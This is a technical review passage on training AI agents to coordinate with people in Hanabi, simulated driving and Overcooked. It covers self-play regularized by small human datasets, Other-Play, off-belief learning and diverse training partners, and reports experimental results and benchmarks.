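CICERO learned from about 40,000 human games and Diplodocus from about 46,000, but few tasks have that many records. An agent may need far fewer if it can learn the skills through self-play and needs human data only to learn which of several workable conventions people follow. For example, an agent that can already drive could probably learn which side of an unmarked road to use by watching one or two local drivers.

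### Tipping self-play towards an existing convention

Lerer and Peysakhovich turned this idea into a training method called observationally augmented self-play. The agent practises in simulation as usual, but it also has a few recorded choices from the group it will later join. Each record consists of a situation s and the action a that a member of the group took in it. Training adjusts the policy π to maximize

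expected reward + λ × Σ log π(a | s)

where the sum runs over the records and λ sets their weight.

Suppose the agent has two records of drivers keeping right. A policy that keeps right 99 percent of the time gets −0.02 from the second term, and one that keeps left 99 percent of the time gets −9.2. Both policies earn the same reward when paired with copies of themselves, so the two records are enough to give the keep-right policy the higher total.

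The second term covers only the recorded situations, unlike a penalty for departing from an anchor policy, so the reward has to shape behavior everywhere else. That can work because Lerer and Peysakhovich assume that the group has settled on an equilibrium. Many policies fit two records, but far fewer are also equilibria. In a tiny game, a program could list every equilibrium and choose the one that best fits the records. That would take too long in larger games, so self-play is used to search for an equilibrium that fits.

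In theory, forcing an agent to match the records risks creating new equilibria. Suppose five agents each choose A or B and score one point for every other agent that makes the same choice. If one agent must always choose A, the other four can settle on B. Each of them scores 3 and would score only 1 by switching, so the group stays split. Reducing λ to zero during training avoids this. Lerer and Peysakhovich kept λ fixed in their experiments and saw no sign of the problem.

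### What a single observation can change

Their theorem concerns a simpler learning process, in which two players take turns replacing their own policy with a best response to the other's. The records affect only the initial policy, which they overwrite in the situations they cover. A convention's basin of attraction is the set of initial policies from which this process reaches that convention.

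The theorem requires that the process always converges and that when one player moves closer to a convention, the other's best response never moves further from it. Under these conditions, records of a convention never shrink its basin of attraction, and at least one observation would enlarge it.

Suppose a driver's initial policy keeps left on three kinds of road and right on two, and a partner does best by keeping to the driver's more common side on every road. The pair will settle on the left. Adding one record of a local driver keeping right on one of the first three roads makes the policy keep right on three roads and left on two, so the pair settles on the right. A record from one of the other two roads changes nothing, because the policy already keeps right there. The value of an observation therefore depends on which road it comes from. The theorem doesn't establish how many observations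 an agent needs, and it doesn't cover neural networks that learn in small steps.

### Three small games

Lerer and Peysakhovich tested the full method in three games, each time placing the trained agent with partners that already shared a convention. In their ten-car traffic game, the agent needed only 20 observations, two from each car, to learn to drive on the same side of the road as the other cars. A clone trained on the same observations could not drive well.

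In the second game, a speaker sees which of three landmarks is the goal and sends one of 20 symbols to a listener, which has to go there. There are 20 × 19 × 18, or 6,840, ways to give each landmark its own symbol. Cloning worked for the speaker, which only had to learn three symbols. The listener also had to learn to move, and cloning it failed badly with fewer than 1,024 observations. Adding self-play let the listener succeed with far fewer.

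The third game, a version of Stag Hunt, has two conventions of unequal value. Stepping on a plant earns an agent 1 point, while stepping on the stag earns both agents 5 if they do it at the same moment. Hunting is a poor choice unless the partner hunts too, and ordinary self-play never discovered it. With a moderate number of observations of agents that hunted, the new method often learned to hunt. It then scored higher than agents that had trained together without observations, so the observations helped it find a better convention as well as a compatible one.

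The partners in all three games were programs. They followed one convention consistently, which a mixed group of people may not do.

### A quarter of a million Hanabi games

*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* describes an attempt to learn from a large and varied group of people, using about 240,000 two-player Hanabi games from Board Game Arena, including weak ones. The games averaged 15.9 points. A model trained to imitate the players averaged 19.7 when paired with itself, partly because it always chose the move to which it assigned the highest probability and so avoided many rare mistakes.

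The researchers built their agent, piKL3, in three steps:

1. They improved the human model. They used piKL, the planning method from Diplomacy, with a range of penalties for departing from the clone. This produced 250,000 games by simulated players of different strengths, and a new model learned to imitate them. It averaged 21.8 to 22.7 points with itself, depending on the penalty.
2. They trained a best response to this model, with a small penalty for moves that the clone considered unlikely.
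3. During play, the agent simulates the results of its possible moves. A strong penalty keeps it close to the best response unless another move looks much better, which helps it avoid blunders in unfamiliar situations.

For comparison, the researchers trained an ordinary best response to the original clone. It averaged 23.2 points with the clone, so much more than the clone scored with itself that they suspected it of exploiting the clone's errors.

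They then recruited 56 people of mixed ability. Each played one game with each agent and one with a human expert who had played Hanabi for more than 500 hours. The participants didn't know which partner was which. The table gives average scores with standard errors and leaves out the separate results for two newcomers.

| Players | With a human expert | With the ordinary best response | With piKL3 |
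|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 14.5 ± 1.5 | 16.7 ± 1.3 | 17.2 ± 1.3 |
| 17 beginners | 9.1 ± 2.7 | 14.8 ± 2.4 | 14.5 ± 2.6 |
| 23 intermediate players | 14.6 ± 2.3 | 19.5 ± 1.6 | 18.5 ± 1.8 |
| 14 experts | 23.1 ± 0.6 | 16.9 ± 2.4 | 19.3 ± 2.1 |

The researchers conclude that piKL3 was a better partner for this mixed group than the human experts were. Its lead was 2.6 points, with a standard error of about 2 if the games are treated as independent, so it could be due to chance. The evidence that the experts play well with each other is much stronger. They follow a few well-known sets of conventions and mostly play on other sites, so the training data contained fewer games like theirs.

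In a second experiment, experts alternated between the two agents for up to 20 games and earned 60 cents per point. They averaged 22.2 points with piKL3 and 21.2 with the ordinary best response, and reached a perfect score in 32 and 23 percent of games. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.097 and p = 0.058), so with this much data, most of the benefit may come from having any human model at all. Both averages were higher than the experts' averages in the first experiment. These players had time to learn each agent's habits over repeated games, but they were also different people with a different incentive.

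### AH2AC2 and the small sample

piKL3's developers say its main limitation is that it needs large amounts of human data. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark, AH2AC2, to encourage methods that need less. Entrants may use 3,079 human games, 1,858 with two players and 1,221 with three. Their agents then play 1,000 games in each setting with human proxies that the organizers keep on their own server, so nobody can train against them.

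The organizers built the proxies from 147,621 games played under H-Group's conventions. They first trained clones to imitate the players, then improved the clones by human-regularized self-play. In three-player games with copies of themselves, the clones lost all their lives 71 percent of the time, compared with 0.3 percent for the finished proxies. In held-out two-player games, the proxies predicted 63 percent of human moves, 3 to 8 percentage points fewer than the clones. The organizers checked one game move by move and judged that the proxies had followed H-Group's conventions 88 percent of the time. They did not test the proxies with people.

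The table shows how the organizers' own agents scored with the proxies.

| Agent | Human games used | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | None | 21.04 | Not tested |
| Best response to a clone | Small sample | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Fictitious co-play | None | 14.01 | 11.55 |
| Other-Play | None | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Human-regularized self-play | Small sample | 12.76 | 14.03 |
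| Ordinary self-play | None | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| Behavioural cloning | Small sample | 2.12 | 3.31 |
| Best response to a clone | Full collection | 22.59 | 18.80 |
| The proxies themselves | Full collection | 22.76 | 20.86 |

In the two-player game, off-belief learning, which uses no human data, beat every method that used the small sample. Dizdarević and colleagues conclude that existing methods can't make good use of so few games. The sample was still useful, though. A clone trained on it lost most of its games, but the best response to that clone scored nearly twice as much as ordinary self-play. With the full collection, the same method gained another 3.2 points in the two-player game and 6.9 in the three-player game. The scores with the full collection may be inflated, since the training clone and the proxies were trained on the same games.

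With the small two-player sample, agents trained by human-regularized self-play scored much lower with the proxies than the best response did, although they predicted more human moves in held-out games (40 percent, compared with 25 percent). This may be because the penalty keeps an agent close to the weak clone's mistakes, while a best response only needs the clone to react to hints roughly as people do. The two agents also used different kinds of neural network, which could have affected their scores.

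Self-play still needs the penalty when it starts from a stronger clone. In a separate experiment, Dizdarević and colleagues used a clone that predicted 67 percent of human moves. Without a penalty, self-play reduced the agent's accuracy to 33 percent, and the agent played poorly with the clone, although it scored well with itself. With a suitable penalty, the agent kept most of its accuracy and scored higher with itself than it did without one.

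Written rules can also replace some recordings. DeepSeek-R1, a language model that the organizers tested without training on Hanabi, averaged 5.4 points with the two-player proxies. Adding a description of H-Group's conventions to its instructions raised its average to 9.9. The organizers ran only 100 games for each version.

### Thirty minutes of driving

In simulated driving, small samples have worked much better. In *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) trained an anchor policy on 30 minutes of data, made up of 200 nine-second recordings from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. They then trained cars by self-play with a small penalty for departing from the anchor policy. A car earned 1 point for reaching its destination, and the simulator removed it if it crashed or left the road.

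The researchers tested the cars in 10,000 new scenes, first with copies of themselves and then in traffic that replayed recorded human trajectories. Without the penalty, a car collided in 8.9 percent of cases when driving with copies and 27.3 percent when driving in recorded traffic. With the penalty, the rates were 6.4 and 14.7 percent. Cornelisse and Vinitsky attribute the improvement partly to larger gaps between cars. Copies can drive very close together because their reactions to each other are completely predictable, but people leave more room. The penalized cars also left the road slightly more often, in part because they had learned some of the anchor's mistakes.

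The recorded cars could not react, so they would drive into the agent even when a human driver might have braked. This test can show whether an agent anticipates ordinary traffic, but not how the agent and a human driver would adjust to each other.

*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* used a faster simulator to vary the amount of recorded human driving given to agents. Each agent practised for the equivalent of 63 years. Agents without human recordings caused collisions in 2.1 percent of test scenes with recorded traffic. The rate fell to 1.4 percent with 10 minutes of recordings and 0.7 percent with 30 minutes. It was 0.6 percent with three hours and 0.8 percent with 30 hours, so the benefit had levelled off. An imitation model trained on 52 days of driving caused collisions in 1.6 percent of scenes, even though its movements were statistically more like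 people's.

The anchor also made collisions less severe. The share of agent-caused collisions with an impact above 15 miles per hour fell from 23.3 to 2.0 percent. Agents without an anchor mostly took the same routes as people but rushed. Their average distance from the person's position was 13.3 metres along the direction of travel and only 2.4 metres to the side. The anchor reduced these distances to 5.6 and 1.3 metres.

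### Rules and maps in place of demonstrations

Even the agents without an anchor used some human data. Every practice scene came from a recording, which supplied the road layout and each car's starting position, direction, and destination. A car that starts in the right-hand lane and has a destination further along that lane can learn which side to use without a demonstration.

The number of these scenes mattered more than the amount of recorded driving. The table shows how often agents caused a collision in 200 especially interactive scenes with recorded traffic.

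| Practice scenes | No demonstrations | 30 minutes of demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46.2% | 34.6% |
| 100 | 29.9% | 18.0% |
| 1,000 | 7.6% | 5.9% |
| 10,000 | 4.1% | 2.4% |
| 50,000 | 4.9% | 2.6% |

Varied practice accounted for most of the reduction in collisions, but demonstrations cut the remaining collisions by nearly half. With 50,000 scenes, increasing the demonstrations to 30 hours lowered the collision rate only to 2.1 percent.

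A designer can also write human conventions into the reward. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues did this in Gigaflow, the system behind *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), which produced robust driving without human demonstrations. According to *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Gigaflow needed nine individually tuned reward terms, along with randomized training conditions, to produce natural and cautious driving. *SHRED* (2026) adds that one policy controlled cars, cyclists and pedestrians, with adjustable inputs that varied their behavior. Designers who tune a reward until the driving looks natural are still using their own knowledge of how people drive.

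An agent can learn a rule such as stopping at a red light from rewards, because a program can check whether a car has obeyed it. It can learn other rules from maps, such as keeping left in London, which a map with lane directions shows. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) uses this kind of information to adapt a driving policy to a new city through self-play on the city's map.

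It's harder to write a reward for courtesy, such as judging how small a gap to accept or when to let someone in. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes a smaller system based on Gigaflow's ideas, trained on a map of Tartu, Estonia, without human driving data. Its cars almost always turned from the correct lane, which the map helps to define. But they ignored stop signs, exploited the reward at traffic lights and relied too much on other cars to cooperate.

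### Quantity, quality and coverage

The number of recorded human decisions is a poor predictor of how useful they will be. Half an hour of driving at ten decisions per second gives about 18,000 examples. The AH2AC2 training sample of 1,000 two-player games contains about 65,000 moves, yet human-regularized self-play gained much less from it. The tests also differ, since Hanabi proxies respond to an agent and recorded cars do not. Still, speed and following distance come up in almost every second of driving, while many Hanabi conventions matter only in particular positions.

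One such convention is the finesse, in which a hint about one card prompts a teammate to play another. Fukushima and Puphal found that such plays after a colour hint made up 1.1 percent of plays in AH2AC2's open two-player games and 2.6 percent in their other collection of human games, which included weaker results. At about 23 plays per game, 1,000 AH2AC2 games would contain roughly 250 examples, spread over many different positions. Agents trained with off-belief learning rarely make this play but still had the best two-player score among methods that used no human data, so an agent can miss a distinctive human convention and lose little on average.

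The quality of human data depends partly on how accurately it was measured. Cornelisse and Vinitsky used only the movements of the car carrying the sensors, because the dataset recorded these more precisely than those of surrounding traffic. A clone trained on this data reached its destination 73 percent of the time when driving that car, while one trained on other vehicles did so only about half the time.

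When an agent has to learn conventions, it also matters whose games it learns from. Fukushima and Puphal point out that AH2AC2's open games skew toward high scores and come from a community that teaches its conventions, so they don't represent typical human play. They suit an agent meant to play with H-Group players, but one meant for Board Game Arena needs examples from that site's regular players. piKL3 had the opposite problem when it played with experts from elsewhere.

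Recordings also leave out most of what can go wrong. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) proposes using self-play to cover the missing situations, but self-play can't show what a person would do in them. In the Waymo data, more than 70 percent of trajectories never cross another vehicle's path, so 200 typical recordings would include fewer than 60 that do. Recording more junctions and merges would teach an agent more about giving way than recording the same amount of open road.

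## Removing arbitrary conventions without human data

Without human recordings to show an agent which conventions people follow, a designer can try to train an agent that does not rely on arbitrary conventions at all. In Hanabi, agents trained separately with this approach now cooperate almost perfectly with each other, but the approach's results with human conventions are much weaker.

### The odd lever

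Hu and colleagues used a simple game to introduce a training method called Other-Play. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers without communicating. For nine of the levers, they score 1 point if they both choose the same one. If they both choose the tenth, they score 0.9.

Self-play agents settle on one of the nine levers worth 1 point, because that is the highest score an agent can get with its copy. These nine levers are interchangeable, so a separately trained partner picks the same one only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. Two players who both look for the one lever that differs from the rest always match and score 0.9 points.

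Other-Play finds the odd lever by changing what training maximizes. Let J(π¹, π²) be the average score when the players use policies π¹ and π². Let Φ be the game's symmetries, meaning all the ways of relabelling its situations and actions that leave the rules and payoffs unchanged. Other-Play maximizes

the average of J(π¹, φ(π²)) over all φ in Φ

where φ(π²) is the partner's policy after relabelling. In the lever game, a relabelling can shuffle the nine equal levers but cannot move the odd one, because that would change its payoff. If both players always pull the same lever worth 1, relabelling sends the partner to each of the nine equally often, and the average is 1/9. If both pull the odd lever, relabelling changes nothing and the average is 0.9. In the experiment, Other-Play agents chose the odd lever and scored 0.9 with separately trained partners.

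Hu and colleagues also prove that if one designer uses Other-Play, the partner's designer cannot do better than to use it too. The proof assumes that the designers share no names for the options. But people often share such cues. In a well-known example from game theory, two friends who lose each other in New York can each think of an obvious place to meet. Other-Play is designed to ignore this kind of knowledge.

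Different designers would also write different code. Wolski and colleagues tested whether such differences affect how well agents play together in the cooperative card game Yokai. They trained Other-Play agents with 22 versions of a program and kept the 11 versions that learned to play well. Agents from different versions averaged 4.85 points together, compared with 4.89 for agents from separate runs of the same version.

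### Shuffling Hanabi's colours

In Hanabi, the symmetries are the 120 ways of swapping the five colours. Swapping the numbers would change the game, because they have a fixed order. In each training game, every agent sees the cards through its own random colour swap, so a hint that one agent gives as red may reach its partner as blue. The hint keeps its literal meaning, because the partner sees the cards in the swapped colours too. But the agents can't agree that red means "discard your fourth card", because the colour the partner sees for a red hint changes from game to game.

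Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with each method, using four network designs. They also tried an extra task in which agents predicted whether each of their cards was playable, discardable or unknown.

| Training | With copies | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD (ordinary self-play) | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with the prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

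The prediction task alone helped slightly more than Other-Play alone. The researchers suggest that it encourages agents to act on literal information.

Shuffling colours does not remove every private code. One Other-Play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Swapping colours leaves that rule intact, and another run could just as well use colour hints for the first card. Treutlein and colleagues show more generally that Other-Play can have several best policies that don't work with each other, and that it has no consistent way to choose among them. They prove that adding a tie-breaking rule solves the problem as Other-Play's inventors posed it. But zero-shot coordination was supposed to avoid arbitrary tie-breaking, so they conclude that the problem needs a different definition.

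Other-Play also improved play with people in a small test. The 20 board game club members averaged 15.75 points with an Other-Play agent, compared with 9.15 with a self-play agent, and they lost all three lives in 45 percent of games instead of 85 percent. Different people played the same deck with each agent, and the Other-Play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two (p = 0.004). Hu and colleagues call these results preliminary. In the later study by Siu and colleagues, people still preferred the hand-written SmartBot to an Other-Play agent.

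The designer has to list the game's symmetries before training starts, which is easy for Hanabi's colours but harder for a busy junction. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, call this requirement the method's big drawback. They note that an existing algorithm can learn symmetries from the game, but only approximately and with no guarantee of finding them all.

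Removing arbitrary signals can also leave agents with no way to communicate. In one OvercookedV2 kitchen where only one cook can see the recipe, Other-Play raised the average cross-play score from −81 to −3, according to figures that Chirra and colleagues reproduce. The same agents scored 121 when paired with their own copies. In cross-play, the cooks probably stopped acting on signals they misread, but the cook who couldn't see the recipe still didn't reliably learn it from the other.

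The same relabelling can also add conventions to training. In *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Hammond, Craggs and colleagues (2024) train an agent with a fixed set of partners but shuffle the labels it sees. A partner that always uses red for one purpose then seems to use blue in the next game, so the agent has to work out the convention while playing. In Hanabi, this raised scores with unfamiliar partners by up to 17 percent.

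### Taking past actions literally

Off-belief learning (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, *Off-Belief Learning*, 2021) aims to prevent private codes without using a list of symmetries. It starts from the difference between what a hint states, such as that a card is green, and what it implies under a convention, such as that the card is playable.

At each decision, the agent assumes that all past actions came from a fixed reference policy, π₀, and that all future actions will come from π₁, the policy it is learning. At the first level, π₀ acts at random. A random player has no reason for choosing one hint over another, so the agent learns nothing from a hint beyond its literal content. But the agent expects its partner to use facts sensibly from now on, so it still has a reason to share them.

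In a small example game, Alice sees a cat or a dog. She can send a signal with a light, end the game for 1 point, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the animal too. Bob then either ends the game for 0.5 points or guesses the animal, gaining 10 points if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong.

Self-play agents learn to use the light as a code and score 10 with copies of themselves. But agents from separate runs learn opposite codes about half the time, and then they score −10 together. With off-belief learning, Bob treats Alice's signal as random, so a guess is worth zero on average and he would end the game for 0.5 instead. Alice therefore expects 0.5 points from using the light, 1 from ending the game and 5 from removing the barrier (10 minus a 5-point penalty). The agents learned to remove the barrier and scored 5 with copies of themselves and with separately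 trained partners.

Training Alice as a best response to a random partner would not have the same effect. She would expect Bob to act at random even after seeing the animal, so she would not pay to show it to him. Hu and colleagues found that agents trained this way ended the game instead.

To calculate the value Q(a) of an action a, the agent considers the hidden situations that could have produced what it has seen, weighted by how likely they would be if everyone had followed π₀. Q(a) is the average score from taking action a in those situations and following π₁ afterwards. The policy is then

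π₁(a) ∝ exp(Q(a)/T)

where a small T makes the agent nearly always choose the action with the highest value.

Hu and colleagues prove, by working backwards from the end of the game, that this gives only one possible policy for a given π₀ and T. On the last turn, π₀ fixes the agent's beliefs and there are no future actions to consider, so each action has a single value. Those values fix the policy for the last turn, which fixes the values for the turn before, and so on. In ordinary self-play, by contrast, the meaning of a signal depends on the policy that the agents are still learning.

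The proof for off-belief learning requires players to take turns. If two drivers choose a side of the road at the same moment, they have no past actions to interpret, and the method can settle on either side, just as self-play can. A designer can pretend that one driver moves first, but the chosen order may change the result.

Hanabi has too many situations to calculate these values exactly, so Hu and colleagues trained a network to guess a player's hand as if all past actions had been random. At each step, the program draws a hand from this network and uses it to simulate the agent's action and its partner's reply. The agent learns from the simulated result, while the game itself continues with the real cards.

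### Adding inferences one level at a time

An agent that never considers its partner's reasons misses useful information. Hu and colleagues therefore repeat the process, using the level-1 policy as the reference for level 2. A level-1 player tends to share facts that its partner can use, so a level-2 player can infer something from the hints a level-1 partner chooses. A level-3 player interprets past actions as if level-2 players had taken them. All training runs start from the same literal reading, so they should develop the same inferences at each level.

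Hu and colleagues tested the agents in two-player games, including games with a clone of people who played on an online board game site.

| Agent | With copies | Cross-play | With the human clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD (ordinary self-play) | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
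| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Teams of level-1 agents scored almost 21 points without any conventions. These agents were cautious, and knew both the colour and the number of more than 60 percent of the cards they played. Higher-level agents took more risks based on what their partner's hints implied, and scored better with every kind of partner in the table.

The table only partly supports the researchers' claim that agents which coordinate better with each other also coordinate better with people. Other-Play had a slightly higher cross-play score than level 1, but scored 5 points less with the clone. How agents reach agreement therefore matters, as well as how closely they agree. Hu and colleagues also acknowledge that their agents lack the human ability to adapt to a partner and introduce new conventions during a game.

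### Keeping agents random during training

Forkel and colleagues found a simpler way to make training runs agree. They increased the small bonus for randomness that many reinforcement-learning programs already use to keep an agent trying different actions. The bonus is α times the policy's entropy, −Σ π(a) × log π(a), which is highest when all actions are equally likely, and they set α much higher than usual.

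A game in which two players each choose option 1, 2 or 3 illustrates the effect. They score 2 if both choose 1 or both choose 2, and −2 if one chooses 1 and the other chooses 2. If either player chooses 3, they score 1. Self-play with little randomness settles on option 1 or option 2, so agents from separate runs score zero on average when paired.

Against a partner who chooses at random, option 1 gives 2, −2 or 1 points with equal probability, an average of one third of a point. Option 3 always gives 1. A strong entropy bonus keeps both agents random enough for option 3 to remain the best choice. With a weak bonus, one agent may drift towards option 1. If it chooses option 1 80% of the time and each other option 10% of the time, its partner averages 1.5 points by also choosing option 1, so both agents settle on that option.

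After training, the researchers make each agent always take its most probable action, which removes the agent's randomness but keeps its preferences. In this example, all the agents then choose option 3 and score 1 with each other.

Forkel and colleagues prove that every cooperative game of the kind they study has a threshold for α above which training reaches the same policy from any starting point. This policy treats symmetrical options alike, even though nobody has listed the symmetries. The proof covers an idealized process that changes the policy smoothly and stores a separate set of probabilities for every situation. An earlier version of the paper extended the result to training with random samples, but the researchers found a mistake in that part of the proof and now offer the extension as a conjecture.

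In two-player Hanabi, raising α from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the average cross-play score from 15.45 to 24.45, while agents playing with copies of themselves still scored about 24.5. With four players, the cross-play score rose from 0.31 to 24.10. Much of the incompatibility between self-play agents in Hanabi therefore came from α, an ordinary training setting.

The method fails when a good plan requires reliable partners. In one version of the cat-and-dog game, Alice loses 8 points by showing Bob the animal, so a correct guess leaves 2 points, while ending the game earns 1. If Bob guesses wrong one time in twenty, showing him the animal is no better than ending the game. The randomness needed to prevent a private code also makes Bob unreliable, so Alice learns to end the game. Similarly, in Yokai, the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when the agents had become too random to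 learn to play well.

### Agents that agree with each other but not with people

In November 2026, Chirra and colleagues paired several existing Hanabi agents with two kinds of partner that follow human conventions. The first kind was the AH2AC2 proxies, which learned from games played under H-Group's conventions. The second was Will-Hanabi, a program the Hanabi community wrote to follow the same conventions. The researchers set it to the basic level. A team that lost all its lives scored zero.

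| Agent | With copies | Cross-play | With AH2AC2 proxies | With Will-Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| High-entropy self-play | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Off-belief learning, level 6 | 24.35 | 24.32 | 14.92 | 5.56 |

High entropy raised the cross-play score by almost 9 points, but the average score with the human proxies was 2 points lower than for ordinary self-play, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

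Off-belief learning at level 4 did much better with the proxies than at level 6, although level 6 had the higher cross-play score. The two agents also used different reinforcement-learning algorithms, so the extra levels may not have caused the difference. Even so, a designer choosing by cross-play score would have picked the worse partner for the proxies.

None of the four agents averaged 6 points with Will-Hanabi, which scores 21.05 with a copy of itself. Will-Hanabi relies on agreed rules about which card a hint refers to, so the literal meaning of a hint is not enough. The proxies may work better with partners that don't follow those rules because they were trained on games by players who sometimes departed from them. Neither test involved people, who might have adjusted to an unfamiliar partner.

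### Which conventions do people and agents share?

You can't tell from scores alone which conventions an agent lacks. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) developed the measure behind the earlier comparison of human plays with the literal content of hints. The convention gap is the failure rate predicted from the hints and visible cards minus the actual failure rate.

Suppose hints have narrowed a card to red or blue and a number from 2 to 5. The next playable cards in those colours are the red 2 and the blue 4. Eight unseen cards match the hints and three are playable, so playing the card should fail five times in eight. If players fail less often than that with such cards, they probably know more than the literal content of the hints.

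Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap averages zero if the partner's choices reveal nothing beyond their literal content, the shuffle is fair and the player has no outside information. A positive gap does not prove that there is an agreed code, because simply hinting at playable cards also produces a positive gap.

People playing with AI partners had a gap of 16.4 percentage points, compared with 26.2 for pairs of people. The gap varied between AI partners. With an agent that chose hints by reasoning about intentions, people's gap was 24.1 points and 14.4 percent of their plays failed. With an agent that did not reason this way, the gap was 6.2 points and 34.4 percent failed. Among off-belief learning agents, the gap rose from 1.6 points at level 1 to 21.7 at level 5.

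In October 2026, Fukushima and Puphal used the measure to find conventions in particular situations. They sorted plays by the partner's last action, the hints a card had received, its position in the hand and other details. They defined the categories using half of the games and measured the gaps in the other half, so that the same chance pattern could not affect both steps.

The agents learned one major human convention without human data: like people, they treated a colour hint as a sign that the card was playable. When a player immediately played a card that a colour hint had pointed to, the gap was 40.9 points for people and 40.3 for level-5 agents. This situation accounted for about three quarters of the level-5 agents' total gap. People may have learned the convention from a guide, but the agents reached it by building on literal hints.

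The main exception was playing a card other than the hinted one, as in the finesse. After such a colour hint, the gap was 61.3 points for people and 13.7 for level-5 agents. Fukushima and Puphal suggest that off-belief learning may be unable to develop this convention, because each level interprets a hint only as the level below would have meant it. Adding levels would not help if no level starts using hints this way.

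People also used conventions earlier in the game. In the first five turns, their gap was 18.3 points, compared with 6.8 for level-5 agents. Even people who had played together only once in the collection, and who appeared in few other games, had an overall gap of 22.1 points. This fits the idea that they already knew a common system before they played together.

A large gap does not measure how much a convention contributes to the score. When the researchers stopped level-5 agents from immediately playing a card after a colour hint, the agents often played it a turn later and lost only 2.0 points. Forbidding them to play cards known only by colour lowered the score by 5.8 points. Blocking eight narrower categories one at a time lowered it by 0.8 points in total, but blocking all eight together lowered it by 1.8. Agents can often use one convention in place of another, so a designer cannot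 judge a convention's importance by removing only that convention.

Agents at different levels also misread each other. Level-1 agents averaged 21.1 points with copies of themselves but 19.3 with level-5 partners. When a level-5 agent played a card immediately after a level-1 partner's colour hint, the play failed 13.3 percent of the time, compared with about 1 percent when its partner was a copy of itself. The level-5 agent treated the hint as a recommendation, but its partner had given it only as information. It could misread a human beginner in the same way.

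Fukushima and Puphal also trained a clone on 1,700 human games to see which conventions it would keep. The clone learned to play a card after a colour hint about that card. But its gap after a colour hint about a different card was −5.7 points, compared with 61.3 for people, so it had lost the convention that most distinguished people from the agents. The researchers did not test the AH2AC2 proxies, which learned from far more games and had further training. If those proxies have also lost some of the rarer human conventions, the 19.70 that level-4 off-belief learning scored with them may overstate how well it would understand experienced human players.

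## Training with many simulated partners and settings

A designer without human recordings can also train an agent with many simulated partners whose habits differ, which rewards the agent for watching its partner and adjusting. On an unmarked road, for example, an agent that meets some cars that keep left and others that keep right could learn to check which way an approaching car is moving. Researchers have tested this mainly in Overcooked, usually involving people only after training.

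### Fictitious co-play

Strouse, McKee and colleagues introduced a two-stage method called fictitious co-play in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021). They first trained 32 agents by self-play, changing only the random seed so that the agents could settle on different habits. They kept three versions of each agent: the untrained network, a version that earned half the final score, and the finished agent. The weaker versions needed no extra training because they were saved from the same runs.

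The researchers then trained a new agent with these 96 partners, drawing one at random for each game. The partners' policies stayed fixed, so the new agent had to do all the adapting. If J(π, πᵢ) is the average score of the new agent π with partner πᵢ, training maximizes

(1/96) × Σ J(π, πᵢ)

The agent's input doesn't identify its partner, but its network has a memory, so the agent can use the partner's earlier moves to estimate how much the partner will help.

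Strouse and colleagues tested which kind of variety mattered by training some agents without the weaker versions and others with partners whose networks also differed in design. The table shows the average number of soups per game with partners the agents had not trained with.

| Test partner | All three versions | Finished partners only | Finished partners, varied networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone of human players | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
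| Self-play agents of mixed skill | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

Including weak partners made the biggest difference. When paired with the human clone, an agent that had practised with all three versions from only four runs delivered 8.4 soups, far more than one that had practised with 32 fully trained partners. Increasing the number of runs from 32 to 128 added almost nothing. An untrained partner rarely does anything useful, so the agent has to learn to get the soup made without much help. This prepared it well for playing with people, who stood still for much of the game, which fully trained self-play agents seldom do.

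### The test with 114 people

Strouse and colleagues then had 114 people play 20 one-minute games each, four in each of the five standard kitchens, and paid them 10 cents per soup. After every two games, participants said which of their last two partners they preferred and how strongly.

Teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered more soups than teams with a self-play agent, an agent from a group of 32 that had trained together, or an agent trained with a human clone (p < 0.001 for each comparison). People also preferred it to each of the others, though the evidence was weakest for the comparison with the clone-trained agent (p = 0.047). In kitchens with two pots, it used both about equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one.

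Human recordings may still be useful despite this result. The researchers had only five recorded games per kitchen, which they split between a clone for training and a clone for testing. The clone-trained agent also practised with a single partner, while the fictitious co-play agent had 96. Even so, people preferred the clone-trained agent to the one from the group of 32 (p = 0.003), although the two did not differ significantly in soups delivered. In the later comparison by Liang and colleagues, clones gave better results with people in some kitchens and simulated partners did in others.

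### Adding variety to the partners

Separate self-play runs may still produce similar partners. One remedy is to reward the partners for differing. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, summarize a method called maximum-entropy population training, which gives partners the reward

r + α × H(π̄)

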